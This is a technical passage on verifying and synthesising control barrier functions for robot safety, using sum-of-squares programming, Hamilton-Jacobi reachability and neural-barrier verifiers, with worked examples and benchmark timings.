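Where x₁ = 0, the action does not affect the rate. The edge of the disc crosses that line at x₂² = θ, where the rate is −θ(1 − θ). This is negative for every θ between 0 and 1, so discs with a radius below 1 are invalid. Discs with a radius of 1 or more are valid, because the rate at the crossing is no longer negative and the action is strong enough everywhere else on the edge. Shrinking a valid certified set can therefore make it invalid.

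Testing a sample of states can miss such a failure. For θ = 0.5, the condition fails only on two arcs of the circle, each less than 6 degrees wide. Twenty evenly spaced test points are 18 degrees apart and can all fall outside both arcs. Ruling out failures between the points requires a bound on how fast the best rate can change between them, and enough points for that bound to guarantee that the condition holds everywhere in between. Kang and colleagues note that the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

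With unlimited actuators, h can fail only in the way it does at x₁ = 0. Clark (2021), in *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions*, shows that h is valid in this case exactly when no boundary state has both L_g h = 0 and L_f h < 0. With input limits, h can also fail where the action affects h but too little to offset the drift.

Sets with corners need more checks, because a verifier has to examine every combination of barriers that can be zero at the same time. *A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (Clark, 2022) gives the example of a diamond, |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, for a system in which the action pushes x₁ directly and x₂ changes at the rate x₁ + 4x₂. An unlimited action can keep the system from crossing any one of the four sides, considered separately. But at the top corner, (0, 1), where two sides meet, x₂ rises at a rate of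 4 whatever the action is, so the system leaves the diamond. With ten barriers there can be 1,023 combinations to check. High-order barriers avoid this growth because each function in the chain after the first protects the one before it.

Verification also has to show that the certified set lies inside the constraint set. A set can be perfectly invariant and still contain collisions.

### Why no known method is fast on every system

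Clark's 2022 paper proves that verification is NP-hard, even when the dynamics and the barrier are polynomials. No fast algorithm is known for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Deciding whether a polynomial r(x₁, …, xₙ) of degree four or more is ever negative was already known to be NP-hard, and the proof turns any such r into a question about a barrier.

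Add one more state variable, xₙ₊₁, and set

h = xₙ₊₁ · r(x₁, …, xₙ)

Suppose the first n variables are constant, xₙ₊₁ increases at rate 1, and the action has no effect. Then L_g h = 0, and because only xₙ₊₁ changes, L_f h = r(x₁, …, xₙ).

Suppose r is negative at some point p, and the system starts with its first n variables at p and xₙ₊₁ = 0. Then h = 0, so the system is initially in the set h ≥ 0. After t seconds, xₙ₊₁ = t and h = t·r(p), which is negative, so the system has left the set and no action could have prevented it.

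If r is never negative, then dh/dt = r ≥ 0 in every state, so h never decreases, and a system that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0.

The set h ≥ 0 can therefore be kept invariant exactly when r is never negative. Constructing h and the dynamics from r takes very little computation, so a fast test for invariance would also be a fast test for whether r is ever negative, which completes the proof.

The action has no effect in this construction, so the difficulty comes entirely from finding the sign of a polynomial in many variables. This worst-case result means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm is fast on every polynomial system, but it doesn't show that any particular robot is hard to verify.

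Exact methods exist for polynomial problems. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes the case of systems without control inputs, where an algorithm can always decide whether suitable coefficients exist once the general form of the invariant set is fixed. However, the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables, n. If the time grows as 2^(2ⁿ), each additional variable squares it. Practical methods therefore solve an easier problem instead.

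### Sums of squares

A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative. For example, x⁴ − 4x² + 5 is never negative because it equals (x² − 2)² + 1². Sum-of-squares programming replaces the requirement that a polynomial be non-negative with the stronger requirement that it be a sum of squares, which a computer can check efficiently for problems of moderate size.

The check works by writing the polynomial as mᵀQm, where m is a list of monomials (products of powers of the variables) and Q is a symmetric matrix. For the example, m = (1, x, x²), and the matrices that reproduce the polynomial are

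Q = [5, 0, q; 0, −4 − 2q, 0; q, 0, 1]

with semicolons between the rows. The number q is free because x² can come either from x · x or from 1 · x². The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some choice of q makes Q positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every vector z. Here this requires −4 − 2q ≥ 0 and q² ≤ 5, so any q between −√5 and −2 will do. Finding such a matrix is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem for which reliable solvers exist.

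Invariance requires dh/dt ≥ 0 only on the boundary, so the program also looks for a polynomial λ such that

dh/dt + λh is a sum of squares

The second term vanishes where h = 0, so dh/dt cannot be negative there. The oscillator shows how much such an expression can prove. Take the disc of radius 1, h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², and the controller u = −x₁x₂/2, which never exceeds ¼ in size inside the disc. Then

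dh/dt = −x₂²(1 − x₂²) + x₁²x₂² = −x₂²h

With λ = x₂², the sum dh/dt + λh is zero, which is trivially a sum of squares. This identity covers all the states, which sampling could only test one by one. Because λ is at most 1 inside the disc, α(h) = h suffices as the rate function.

The phrase "some allowed action" must still be expressed as polynomials. One way is to name a controller, as here, but the proof may then fail because the controller was a poor choice. Clark's 2022 method avoids this choice with Farkas's lemma. By this lemma, either some action satisfies a list of linear inequalities, or some non-negative weighting of the inequalities adds up to a contradiction, as equal weights did for the robot between two people. The program proves that no boundary state has such a weighting. The weights add variables, which makes the matrices larger.

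Many robots also have sines and cosines in their dynamics. Clark treats the sine and cosine of an angle as two state variables, s and c, with s² + c² = 1, and *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) does the same. The new system is polynomial and describes the same motion exactly. If nothing else depends on the angle itself, s and c can replace it, so the system gains only one variable.

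The size of Q limits the approach. For n state variables and a polynomial of degree 2d, the list m has C(n + d, d) entries, the number of ways to choose d things from n + d, and Q has that many rows and columns.

| State variables | Degree of the polynomial | Rows in Q | Distinct entries in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 120 |
| 12 | 4 | 91 | 4,186 |
| 12 | 6 | 455 | 103,740 |

The relevant degree is that of the whole expression being tested, which is often higher than the degree of h. If h has degree 4 and the dynamics are cubic, the gradient of h has degree 3 and dh/dt has degree 6. Even a rigid drone has twelve state variables, counting three position coordinates, three orientation coordinates and the rates of all six.

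### Searching for the barrier and the controller together

When h is unknown, the conditions contain products of unknowns. A system with one state variable shows the effect. Let dx/dt = x + u with u between −1 and 1, so that the drift pushes the state away from zero and pushes harder further out. The largest control-invariant set is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, since beyond it the drift is stronger than the actuator. Now search for a barrier h = 1 − ax² and a controller u = −kx, with a and k both unknown:

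dh/dt = −2ax(x − kx) = 2a(k − 1)x²

The product ak makes the condition bilinear, meaning it is linear in a when k is fixed and linear in k when a is fixed. In this small case, dividing by a leaves only k ≥ 1. With many coefficients, the products remain, the solutions no longer form a convex set, and the semidefinite solver cannot find all the unknowns at once. The conditions in Chaubey and colleagues' paper contain three kinds of product: the gradient of h times the controller, h times λ, and h times the polynomials that enforce the input limits.

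The usual remedy is to alternate between two semidefinite programs, solving for h with the controller and λ fixed, then for the controller and λ with h fixed. In the one-variable example, the controller's output must stay within ±1 throughout the certified set, which requires a ≥ k². If the search starts at k = 2, the best barrier has a = 4 and certifies −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5. With a = 4 fixed, every k from 1 to 2 is acceptable. If the solver returns k = 2 again, the search stalls at half the achievable width. If it returns k = 1.5, the next barrier has a = 2.25 and certifies a wider interval.

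Chaubey and colleagues require each new certified set to contain the previous one, so they can stop after any completed round and still have a valid barrier. They need a starting controller for which some barrier exists, and the method reports failure without one. Clark's version can start from any h, such as the constraint function. It adds a penalty term that makes the conditions easy to satisfy, and each half-step shrinks this term or leaves it unchanged. If the term reaches zero, h is valid. Clark proves that the procedure stops after finitely many rounds, but it produces no barrier if the term is still positive when it stops.

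Kang and colleagues avoid alternation by computing polynomial lower bounds on the lowest boundary rate as a function of the barrier's parameters, then maximising those bounds. The bounds converge to the true function as the polynomials' degree increases, so the method can get past points where an alternating search would get stuck. The method requires larger semidefinite programs, which limit it to systems with few state variables, and its demonstrations use the two-variable oscillator.

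### What a failed search means

A successful sum-of-squares program proves that a barrier is valid, up to the solver's rounding errors. The degrees of λ and the other multipliers must be fixed in advance, so, as Clark points out, failure shows only that no certificate of those degrees exists. For a set with the right regularity properties, a certificate of some degree exists whenever the set can be kept invariant, but that degree isn't known in advance.

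Wu and colleagues give an example in which no degree is high enough. Let dx/dt = x, with starting states x³ ≥ 0 and unsafe states x ≤ −1. The system starts at zero or to the right of it and never moves left, so it is safe, and h = x is a valid certificate. To prove that h is non-negative on the starting states, the program has to find sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ with

x = σ₀(x) + x³σ₁(x)

Setting x = 0 gives σ₀(0) = 0. A sum of squares that is zero at x = 0 is divisible by x², so the right side is divisible by x². The left side is not, so no such σ₀ and σ₁ exist. The failure comes from how the problem was written, since describing the same starting states as x ≥ 0 would have allowed σ₀ = 0 and σ₁ = 1.

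Loosening each condition by a small tolerance fixes this on bounded domains. Wu and colleagues show that every valid polynomial certificate there then has a sum-of-squares form. However, a solution of the loosened conditions may not be a valid certificate, so it has to be checked again.

Proving a candidate invalid requires a witness, a boundary state where every allowed action lets h fall below zero. Kang and colleagues' verification method can find one. For the disc with θ = 0.1, it found the two states with x₁ = 0, where the best achievable rate of change of h is −0.09. A plain sum-of-squares program for the same disc is infeasible but gives no witness. A witness rules out only that candidate, so another barrier for the same machine may still exist. Even Kang and colleagues' synthesis method cannot prove that a family of candidates contains no valid barrier.

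### System sizes and solution times

A cruder check makes larger systems manageable. In *Fast Verification of Control Barrier Functions via Linear Programming*, Pond and Hale (2022) require Q to be diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix is always positive semidefinite, and a linear program can check the condition because it consists of linear inequalities. However, some sums of squares fail this test. For example, x⁴ − 4x² + 5 is positive everywhere but fails because diagonal dominance requires |q| ≤ 1 in the third row of Q and q ≤ −2 in the second.

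Pond and Hale verified barriers for satellites approaching a target in orbit, with six state variables per satellite. For one satellite, the linear program took 1.0 seconds and the semidefinite program took 1.7. For seven satellites, or 42 state variables, the linear program took 156.5 seconds, 95 per cent less than the semidefinite program's 3,423.7. Both methods confirmed every barrier.

This case is favourable because the orbital dynamics are linearised, thrust is unlimited, and each barrier is quadratic and depends on only one satellite. The programs also checked only invariance. The barrier adds a multiple of the squared speed to the squared distance, so a satellite inside the keep-out radius counts as certified if it moves fast enough. Proving that the satellites keep their distance would also require checking that the certified set lies inside the constraint set.

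Barrier synthesis for nonlinear machines is still limited to much smaller systems. In September 2026, Chaubey and colleagues reported computation times for a vehicle that turns as it drives (five state variables) and a drone that moves in a vertical plane (six), each avoiding a round obstacle. The barriers are polynomials of degree 4.

| Work | System | State variables | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
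| Pond and Hale | Seven satellites, linearised | 42 | Verify given barriers, semidefinite program | 57 min |
| Pond and Hale | Seven satellites, linearised | 42 | Verify given barriers, linear program | 2.6 min |
| Chaubey and colleagues | Turning vehicle | 5 | Find a barrier and a controller together | 5.9 min |
| Chaubey and colleagues | Planar drone | 6 | Find a barrier and a controller together | 114.4 min |
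| Chaubey and colleagues | Turning vehicle | 5 | Find several barriers with fixed actions | 0.20 min |
| Chaubey and colleagues | Planar drone | 6 | Find several barriers with fixed actions | 0.43 min |

The joint search certified about 56 per cent of randomly sampled states for both machines. The faster method pairs each barrier with one constant action, which removes the products of unknowns and makes every step convex. Each new barrier has to meet its condition only outside the region that earlier barriers cover. Seven barriers for the vehicle and six for the drone certified more than 99 per cent of the samples. The two methods ran on different test settings, so their coverage and times are not directly comparable, but the gap in time shows how much of the computing time goes into searching for a controller.

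The way the dynamics are represented in the program also affects the result. Chaubey and colleagues compared their exact treatment of sines and cosines with a standard alternative, which divides the circle of headings into sectors and approximates the dynamics in each by polynomials with an error bound. With 16 sectors, the joint search took 32.8 minutes for the vehicle and certified 51 per cent of the samples. They then tested each barrier as a filter in 500 simulated drives to a goal behind the obstacle. No drive ended in a collision, but the vehicle reached its goal in all 500 drives with the exact version and in only 92 with the approximate one. The median closest approach to the obstacle was about 1 mm with the exact version and 31 cm with the approximate one. Both barriers were valid, but the error allowances made the approximate one too conservative for the task.

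The proof also shows how small the gain a in α(h) = ah can be. The multiplier λ acts as a gain that varies with the state, so a second program computes an upper bound on λ over the certified set. Any constant a above that bound keeps the barrier condition feasible throughout the set, at least in continuous time. The bounds were 0.65 per second for the vehicle and 3.06 per second for the drone.

Engineers also use sums of squares to build the safe sets that backup controllers steer towards. Here too, *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) leaves higher-dimensional polynomial systems to future work. Neural networks can represent barriers for larger systems, but training a network does not prove that its barrier is valid.

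### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Sum-of-squares synthesis fixes the form of h and accepts whatever set that form can describe. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest control-invariant set directly, and the dynamics need not be polynomial. It starts from a constraint function c(x) that is non-negative where the safety requirement holds, which for the car is the gap s. For each starting state, it asks how low c must fall if the controller acts as well as it can:

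V(x) = the highest achievable value of the minimum of c along the trajectory

Some sequence of actions keeps the system in the constraint set forever exactly when V(x) ≥ 0. For the car on the approach, V is s − v²/8, the gap left after full braking, which is the same as the car's existing barrier.

For other systems, a computer calculates V on a grid of states, working backwards from a horizon of zero. At that horizon V equals c. To extend the horizon by a short time step, the computer updates each grid point by

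new V(x) = the smaller of c(x) and the best old V among the states reachable in one step

It repeats this until the values stop changing. For the car at 1 m and 6 m/s, a horizon of zero gives V = 1. With a horizon of half a second, the car covers 2.5 m even under full braking, so V = −1.5. The car would stop after 1.5 seconds, so V stays at −3.5 for all longer horizons. As the time step shrinks, the update becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. If a disturbance acts on the system, each step also accounts for the worst disturbance.

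*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that if a valid barrier's certified set lies within the constraint set, it also lies within the set V ≥ 0. It also shows that V meets the barrier condition for every α wherever V has a gradient, because some allowed action keeps V from falling. If V is differentiable throughout that set, it is therefore a valid barrier with the largest possible certified set. However, V is often not differentiable everywhere. It typically has a kink where two manoeuvres are equally good, such as passing a pillar on the left or on the right, and L_f V and L_g V are undefined there.

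The controller that maximises V is also a poor filter. In states where V equals c, it never lets the system move closer to the constraint, which is the overly strict rule that α was introduced to relax. Engineers have often used this controller only near the boundary, but switching abruptly between the proposed action and the safest one makes the machine jerk. Choi and colleagues instead multiply c by e^(γt), where t is the time since the start, before taking the minimum. This factor is positive, so the signs don't change and the safe set for a given horizon stays the same. The new function satisfies the barrier condition with α(h) = γh wherever it is differentiable, so a quadratic program can choose the action. They tested the method on a system like the car and on a simple steered vehicle. *Viscosity CBFs*, a 2025 paper, also connects the two frameworks.

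The size of the grid limits which systems this method can handle. With 50 points per dimension, three state variables need 125,000 points and six need about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. At eight bytes per value, one copy of the six-dimensional table takes 125 GB, which a large workstation can hold, but a seventh variable increases this to more than 6 TB. Halving the grid spacing in six dimensions multiplies the number of points by 64. Choi and colleagues cite methods that reduce the computation, but say that most numerical methods still suffer from this growth.

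A neural network can store V in its weights instead of a table, so memory no longer multiplies with each added dimension. Training makes the network approximately satisfy the equation at sampled states, but the size of the errors elsewhere is unknown. A grid also has errors because V is interpolated between grid points, so both methods produce only a candidate barrier. Clark shows that sum-of-squares methods can in principle verify the interpolated grid version, because it is a polynomial on each cell.

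### Systems whose structure makes the task easy

The hardness proof uses polynomials of degree four or more. A quadratic polynomial is non-negative exactly when it is a sum of squares, so if the dynamics and controller are linear and the barrier is quadratic, requiring a sum of squares is no stricter than requiring non-negativity. The matrix Q then has only n + 1 rows, or 13 for twelve state variables.

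Nonlinear machines benefit from this near an equilibrium, such as a drone's hover. Clark's recipe is to approximate the dynamics there by a linear system and to choose a linear controller that brings it back to the equilibrium x*. Solving a linear matrix equation, the Lyapunov equation, then gives a positive definite matrix P, and the candidate is

h = ε − (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*)

This barrier is valid for a small enough ε, provided that the actions can steer the linear model to any state and that the equilibrium action is not at a limit. This is because the nonlinear terms and the required corrections both shrink towards the equilibrium. The only number left to find is ε, which can be raised until the sum-of-squares proof fails or the set touches the edge of the constraint set.

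However, the certified set may be small. When Clark tried the recipe on a drone model with six state variables, the set shrank as the thrust limits tightened. The set's size also depends on whether the proof relies on a specific controller. For dx/dt = x + u, the controller u = −2x stays within its limits only for −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, so a proof that relies on it can certify at most that interval. With the same family of barriers, a proof that allows any action within the limits certifies the full interval from −1 to 1.

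Some systems need hardly any computation. If the actuators can push every state variable independently and without limit, L_g h is zero only where the gradient of h is zero, so any smooth h with a non-zero gradient on its boundary is valid. The robot whose action is its velocity meets this condition, except that its speed is limited. Kang and colleagues also point to barriers built by hand for controllable linear systems and for Euler–Lagrange systems, which are mechanical systems that include robot arms. If each joint of an arm has a guaranteed braking acceleration whatever the other joints do, every joint limit can have its own stopping-distance barrier, like the car's.

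Other kinds of structure also help with synthesis. *Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* (2025) gives algorithms for systems that switch between several modes, where the state's rate of change in each mode is a linear function of the state plus a constant. *Leveraging Equivariances and Symmetries in the Control Barrier Function Synthesis* (2025) uses symmetry. If a vehicle behaves the same way at every position and heading, a barrier computed for one obstacle also works for a shifted or rotated copy of that obstacle.

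## Training a neural barrier and verifying it

A neural barrier replaces the polynomial of sum-of-squares methods with a neural network that takes the state as input and returns h. An engineer can train it on any dynamics that a computer can evaluate, and enlarge it until it fits an irregular safe region. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) includes test systems that show why this flexibility is useful. One has exponential and sine terms in its dynamics, and another has to avoid both a disc and an L-shaped block. A third, the Darboux system, is polynomial, but semidefinite programming reportedly cannot find a barrier of degree below six for it.

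Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. Two common activations are ReLU, max(0, y), which makes h piecewise linear with kinks, and tanh, an S-shaped curve, which makes h smooth. The choice of activation determines which proof methods are available.

### The training loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly h violates the requirements at sampled states. Let r*(x) be the value of the barrier condition under the best allowed action:

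r*(x) = max over allowed u of [L_f h + L_g h·u + α(h)]

With [z]₊ short for max(0, z), a typical loss is

w₁ · mean of [ε − h(x)]₊ over safe samples

+ w₂ · mean of [ε + h(x)]₊ over unsafe samples

+ w₃ · mean of [−r*(x)]₊ over samples with h ≥ 0

where ε is a small margin and the weights w are positive. The w₂ term pushes h below zero outside the constraint set. The w₃ term penalises certified states where no allowed action meets the barrier condition. These two terms cover validity, but a function that is negative everywhere would satisfy both with an empty certified set. The w₁ term rules that out.

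Vertovec and colleagues first train the network to separate safe from unsafe states and then phase in the barrier condition. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) solves a CBF-QP with slack at each sample and penalises both the slack and the size of the correction, which favours barriers that interfere less with the policy.

A loss of zero proves nothing about the states between the samples. Take the earlier system dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, and suppose that |x| must stay below 1.1. A network with two ReLU neurons can represent

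h = 1.05 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = 1.05 − |x|

With α(h) = h, this gives r* = 2.05 − 2|x|. If there is a sample at every multiple of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the outermost safe samples, at ±1.0, have h = 0.05 and r* = 0.05, and the nearest unsafe ones, at ±1.1, have h = −0.05. Every term of the loss is zero, but r* is negative for |x| between 1.025 and 1.05, so the barrier is invalid.

The filter fails even before the program becomes infeasible. At x = 1 it accepts u = −0.95, which still moves the state outwards at 0.05 per second. Once the state passes 1, no correction can bring it back.

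### Returning counterexamples to the learner

Engineers therefore pair training with a verifier, a program that either proves the barrier valid or returns a counterexample, which is a state where the barrier fails. They add the counterexample to the training set, resume training, and run the verifier on the new candidate. This method is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

In the example, the verifier might return x = 1.04. Retraining could lower the constant from 1.05 to 1.03, which removes that state from the certified set but leaves a narrower strip of failures between 1.015 and 1.03. The barrier becomes valid only when the constant reaches 1. But the w₁ term pushes h to at least 0.01 at the sample x = 1, which needs a constant of at least 1.01. These requirements conflict because x = 1 is on the edge of the largest control-invariant set. SEEV takes its safe samples only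 from a given set of starting states, which makes such conflicts less likely.

The loop can take many rounds and may not converge. Each round runs the verifier, so the verifier's speed limits the size of system the method can handle. For this reason, *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues) puts a fast verifier based on bounds inside the training loop.

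### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver looks for values that make a logical formula true. To verify a barrier, the engineer writes a formula that is true for any state that makes the barrier invalid, which is either a state outside the constraint set with h ≥ 0 or a certified state with r* < 0. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the barrier is valid. If it finds one, that state is a counterexample.

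The solver dReal accepts formulas with exponentials, sines and tanh, so it suits almost any network and any dynamics. Its proofs that no counterexample exists are reliable, but because it works to a numerical tolerance, a counterexample it reports may only come close to violating the barrier conditions. Fossil, a software tool for learning barriers, couples a neural learner to solvers of this kind.

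The formula is hard to check because it contains every neuron, with each layer nested inside the next, and the network's gradient. According to SEEV, dReal can typically handle only three state variables or small networks.

### Enumerating the pieces of a ReLU network

ReLU networks allow a different exact method. Each neuron is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero. The states that activate the same neurons form a piece on which h is a linear function of the state plus a constant, so its gradient is constant there. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) bases its conditions on these pieces. On each piece that the boundary h = 0 crosses, the verifier must show that some allowed action keeps h from falling. Where pieces meet, h has a kink and no gradient, so the verifier must instead show that some allowed action moves the state into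 an adjoining piece in a direction along which h does not fall.

A network with N neurons can have up to 2^N pieces (*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, 2025), but only those at the boundary matter for the barrier condition. To find them, SEEV draws a line from a safe sample to an unsafe one. The line must cross h = 0, and SEEV starts its search from the piece at the crossing. It switches one neuron at a time between active and inactive, and uses a linear program to test whether the resulting neighbour also touches the boundary. It repeats this from each new piece until it has found every piece on that connected part of the boundary. The verifier settles most pieces with fast sufficient tests and solves the full nonlinear problem only for the rest.

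Training can also reduce the number of boundary pieces that must be verified. SEEV adds a loss term that rewards similar activation patterns near the boundary. For a spacecraft approaching a target, with six state variables and a barrier network of four layers of eight neurons, the strongest setting of this term cut the number of pieces from more than 6,200 to 627, and the barrier still covered the same share of the safe region.

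In a separate timing test, SEEV verified a barrier for the spacecraft in 60 seconds, compared with 299 seconds for the 2023 method. On a system with eight state variables, SEEV took 22 seconds, while the 2023 method and the solvers dReal and Z3 had not finished after three hours. Verification time follows the number of boundary pieces more closely than the number of neurons. A Darboux barrier with two layers of 512 neurons had only 15 boundary pieces and took 3.3 seconds to verify. For the spacecraft, widening a two-layer network from 8 to 16 neurons per layer raised the number of pieces from 2,753 to 204,175 at the weakest setting of the extra loss term.

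### Bounding the network over whole regions

Bound propagation is faster than exact methods but less precise. It computes a guaranteed range for the value of the barrier condition over a whole region of states. If the lower end is zero or more, every state in the region satisfies the condition. If the range is too wide to decide, the verifier splits the region and repeats the computation on each part, a scheme known as branch and bound.

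The bounds come from replacing each activation with two straight lines. If a ReLU neuron's input y lies between −1 and 2, its output lies between 0 and (2/3)(y + 1). Carrying such lines through all the layers gives two linear functions of the state that bound h from below and above.

The barrier condition also includes the gradient of h, which is harder to bound. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer, each containing the derivatives of that layer's activations. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bounds this product for ReLU networks. Vertovec and colleagues extend the idea to smooth activations such as tanh, and bound the gradient with linear functions of the state instead of the constant intervals used by simpler methods.

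They first bound each activation's derivative between two lines. The chain rule then multiplies uncertain quantities together, and a product of two linear functions is no longer linear. McCormick relaxation, a technique from 1976, restores linearity. Suppose a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀ throughout the region. Then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀

The right side is linear in a and b. The upper limits of a and b give a second lower bound in the same way, and Vertovec and colleagues average the two bounds. Splitting works because the error in the first bound is exactly (a − a₀)(b − b₀), so halving both ranges cuts the largest possible error to a quarter.

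The dynamics f and g also need linear bounds. The method expands each to first order around the centre of the region and adds a guaranteed bound on the remainder. It then uses McCormick relaxation to bound the products of the gradient with f and g, and sets each actuator to whichever of its limits gives the better bound. The result is one linear function that lies below r* everywhere in the region.

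The regions are simplices, the generalisation of triangles to n dimensions, with n + 1 corners. A linear function takes its lowest value on a simplex at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. For each simplex there are three outcomes:

- The bounds show that the barrier condition holds, or that the simplex lies outside the certified set, and the verifier moves on.
- The opposite bounds prove a violation, so the barrier is invalid and the verifier has a counterexample.
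- Neither proof succeeds, and the verifier cuts the simplex in two across its longest edge.

Boxes would be simpler than simplices, but the condition usually couples several state variables, which makes cuts along one axis at a time less effective. Each simplex can be checked independently, so a graphics processor can check them in large batches.

### How long the proofs took

Vertovec and colleagues tested the method with tanh networks on six systems, using a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card. The method proved all six barriers valid. In the table, [64, 64] means two hidden layers of 64 neurons each.

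| Benchmark | State variables | System | Network | Time | Regions checked | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | Exponential and sine terms, no action | [64, 64] | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | Cubic term, disc and L-shaped obstacles, no action | [64, 64] | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 | 3 | Aircraft with a fixed steering rule, round obstacle | [64, 64] | 25.4 s | 25,446 | Timed out |
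| Darboux | 2 | Quadratic terms, no action | [128, 256, 128] | 145 s | 9,142 | Timed out |
| 2D-Control | 2 | Two bounded actions, round obstacle | [64, 64, 8] | 5.86 s | 4,608 | Not run |
| Cart-Pole | 4 | Cart balancing a pole, one bounded force | [64, 64] | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | Not run |

Bound propagation was more than 300 times as fast as dReal on the two systems that dReal finished. All four comparisons with dReal use systems without an action, so the verifier only checks fixed behaviour. The last two rows are closer to what a safety filter needs, because the verifier must show that every certified state has an allowed action.

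The cart-pole result also depends on the edges of the region being verified. The safety requirement limits only the cart's position, to within 2 m of the centre, while the verification covers pole tilts only up to 30 degrees. To guarantee that the system stays safe forever, the certified set must also keep it from leaving the region through those other edges, because nothing is proved beyond them.

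### What makes verification expensive

Total verification time is the number of regions multiplied by the average time to check each one. That average was about 1.2 milliseconds for Barrier 2 and about 0.7 for Cart-Pole, which have hidden layers of the same size. It was about 16 milliseconds for Darboux, whose network has some 15 times as many weights as Barrier 2's. A larger network therefore makes each region slower to check. State dimension mostly affects the number of regions, which rose from 1,432 for Barrier 2 to three million for Cart-Pole. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which uses branch and bound for a related kind of certificate, warns that this growth can eventually make formal verification intractable.

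Verification also takes more regions when the barrier is closer to failing. In the Darboux example, the mesh stayed coarse where the condition held by a wide margin and became fine where h or the condition was close to zero. A bound is conclusive for a region only if its error is smaller than the true value's distance from zero. If the error shrinks with the square of the region's width, a margin 100 times smaller requires regions 10 times narrower, which in four dimensions can mean 10,000 times as many.

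This makes large certified sets harder to verify. On the boundary of the car's stopping-distance barrier, full braking satisfies the condition with equality, so a verifier whose bounds have any error there would keep splitting the region forever. The same happens wherever the boundary of the largest control-invariant set lies inside the constraint set. A barrier that requires less than full actuator authority certifies fewer states but is much easier to verify.

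### Results from 2026

Tightening the bounds is one way to move the limit. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute the exact range of the derivative of tanh over any interval. The derivative peaks at zero and falls away on both sides, so its range follows from the endpoints and whether the interval contains zero. Their method, LightCROWN, raised verification success rates to as high as 100 per cent on systems including a pendulum, a steered car and a drone in a vertical plane. However, it looks for the boundary by keeping grid boxes where h is positive at some corners and negative at others, which assumes that h is roughly monotonic within each box. The method would miss a small loop of boundary inside a box, or a bulge through one face, because h would have the same sign at every corner.

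Exploiting special structure in the dynamics has produced much larger gains. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) verifies neural barriers for discrete-time monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. The method also requires that raising the variables of an unsafe state never makes it safe. Traffic density on a motorway meets both conditions.

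For such systems they train a network that is monotone by construction. In this report's sign convention, h never increases as the state variables increase. For a box of states with lowest corner "low" and highest corner "high", the verifier checks that if h(low) ≥ 0, then h is also non-negative one step after "high". This check covers every state x in the box with h(x) ≥ 0. For any such x, h(low) ≥ h(x) ≥ 0, so h is non-negative at the successor of "high". The successor of x is no higher in any variable than the successor of "high", so h is non-negative there too. The training loss consists of these corner checks, so a loss of zero proves that h stays non-negative after one step from every state in the boxes checked where h ≥ 0.

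Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables in 787 seconds and a motorway model with 1,000 state variables in 542 seconds. On a population model, their method handled 100 variables in about 10 seconds, while a competing counterexample-guided method took 47.5 seconds with two variables and did not converge within 12 hours with three. The number of simulator queries their method needs grows linearly with dimension, provided that the number of boxes does not also grow.

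The car approaching a wall also has this structure if its state is its closeness to the wall and its closing speed. A robot that can go around a pillar does not, because moving further in the same direction can take it from an unsafe position back to a safe one. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their bounds may then be too loose to certify it. Obstacles like the pillar would also still violate the condition on the unsafe set.

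### Using a neural barrier without a proof

Many machines are still too complicated for any of these verifiers. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) trains a barrier for a drone with 12 state variables and checks it only at sampled states. The paper describes the result as a statistical estimate of where the conditions hold.

Such estimates are useful for comparing candidates and finding gross errors. If 10,000 randomly chosen certified states all pass, the share that fails is below about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But a policy does not visit states at random. In the one-variable example, the failing strip makes up only 2.4 per cent of the certified set, yet it lies along the edge and every path out of the set crosses it, so a policy that keeps pushing outwards will reach it. Samples taken near h = 0, or from runs in which the policy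 pushes against the filter, are therefore more informative than uniform ones.

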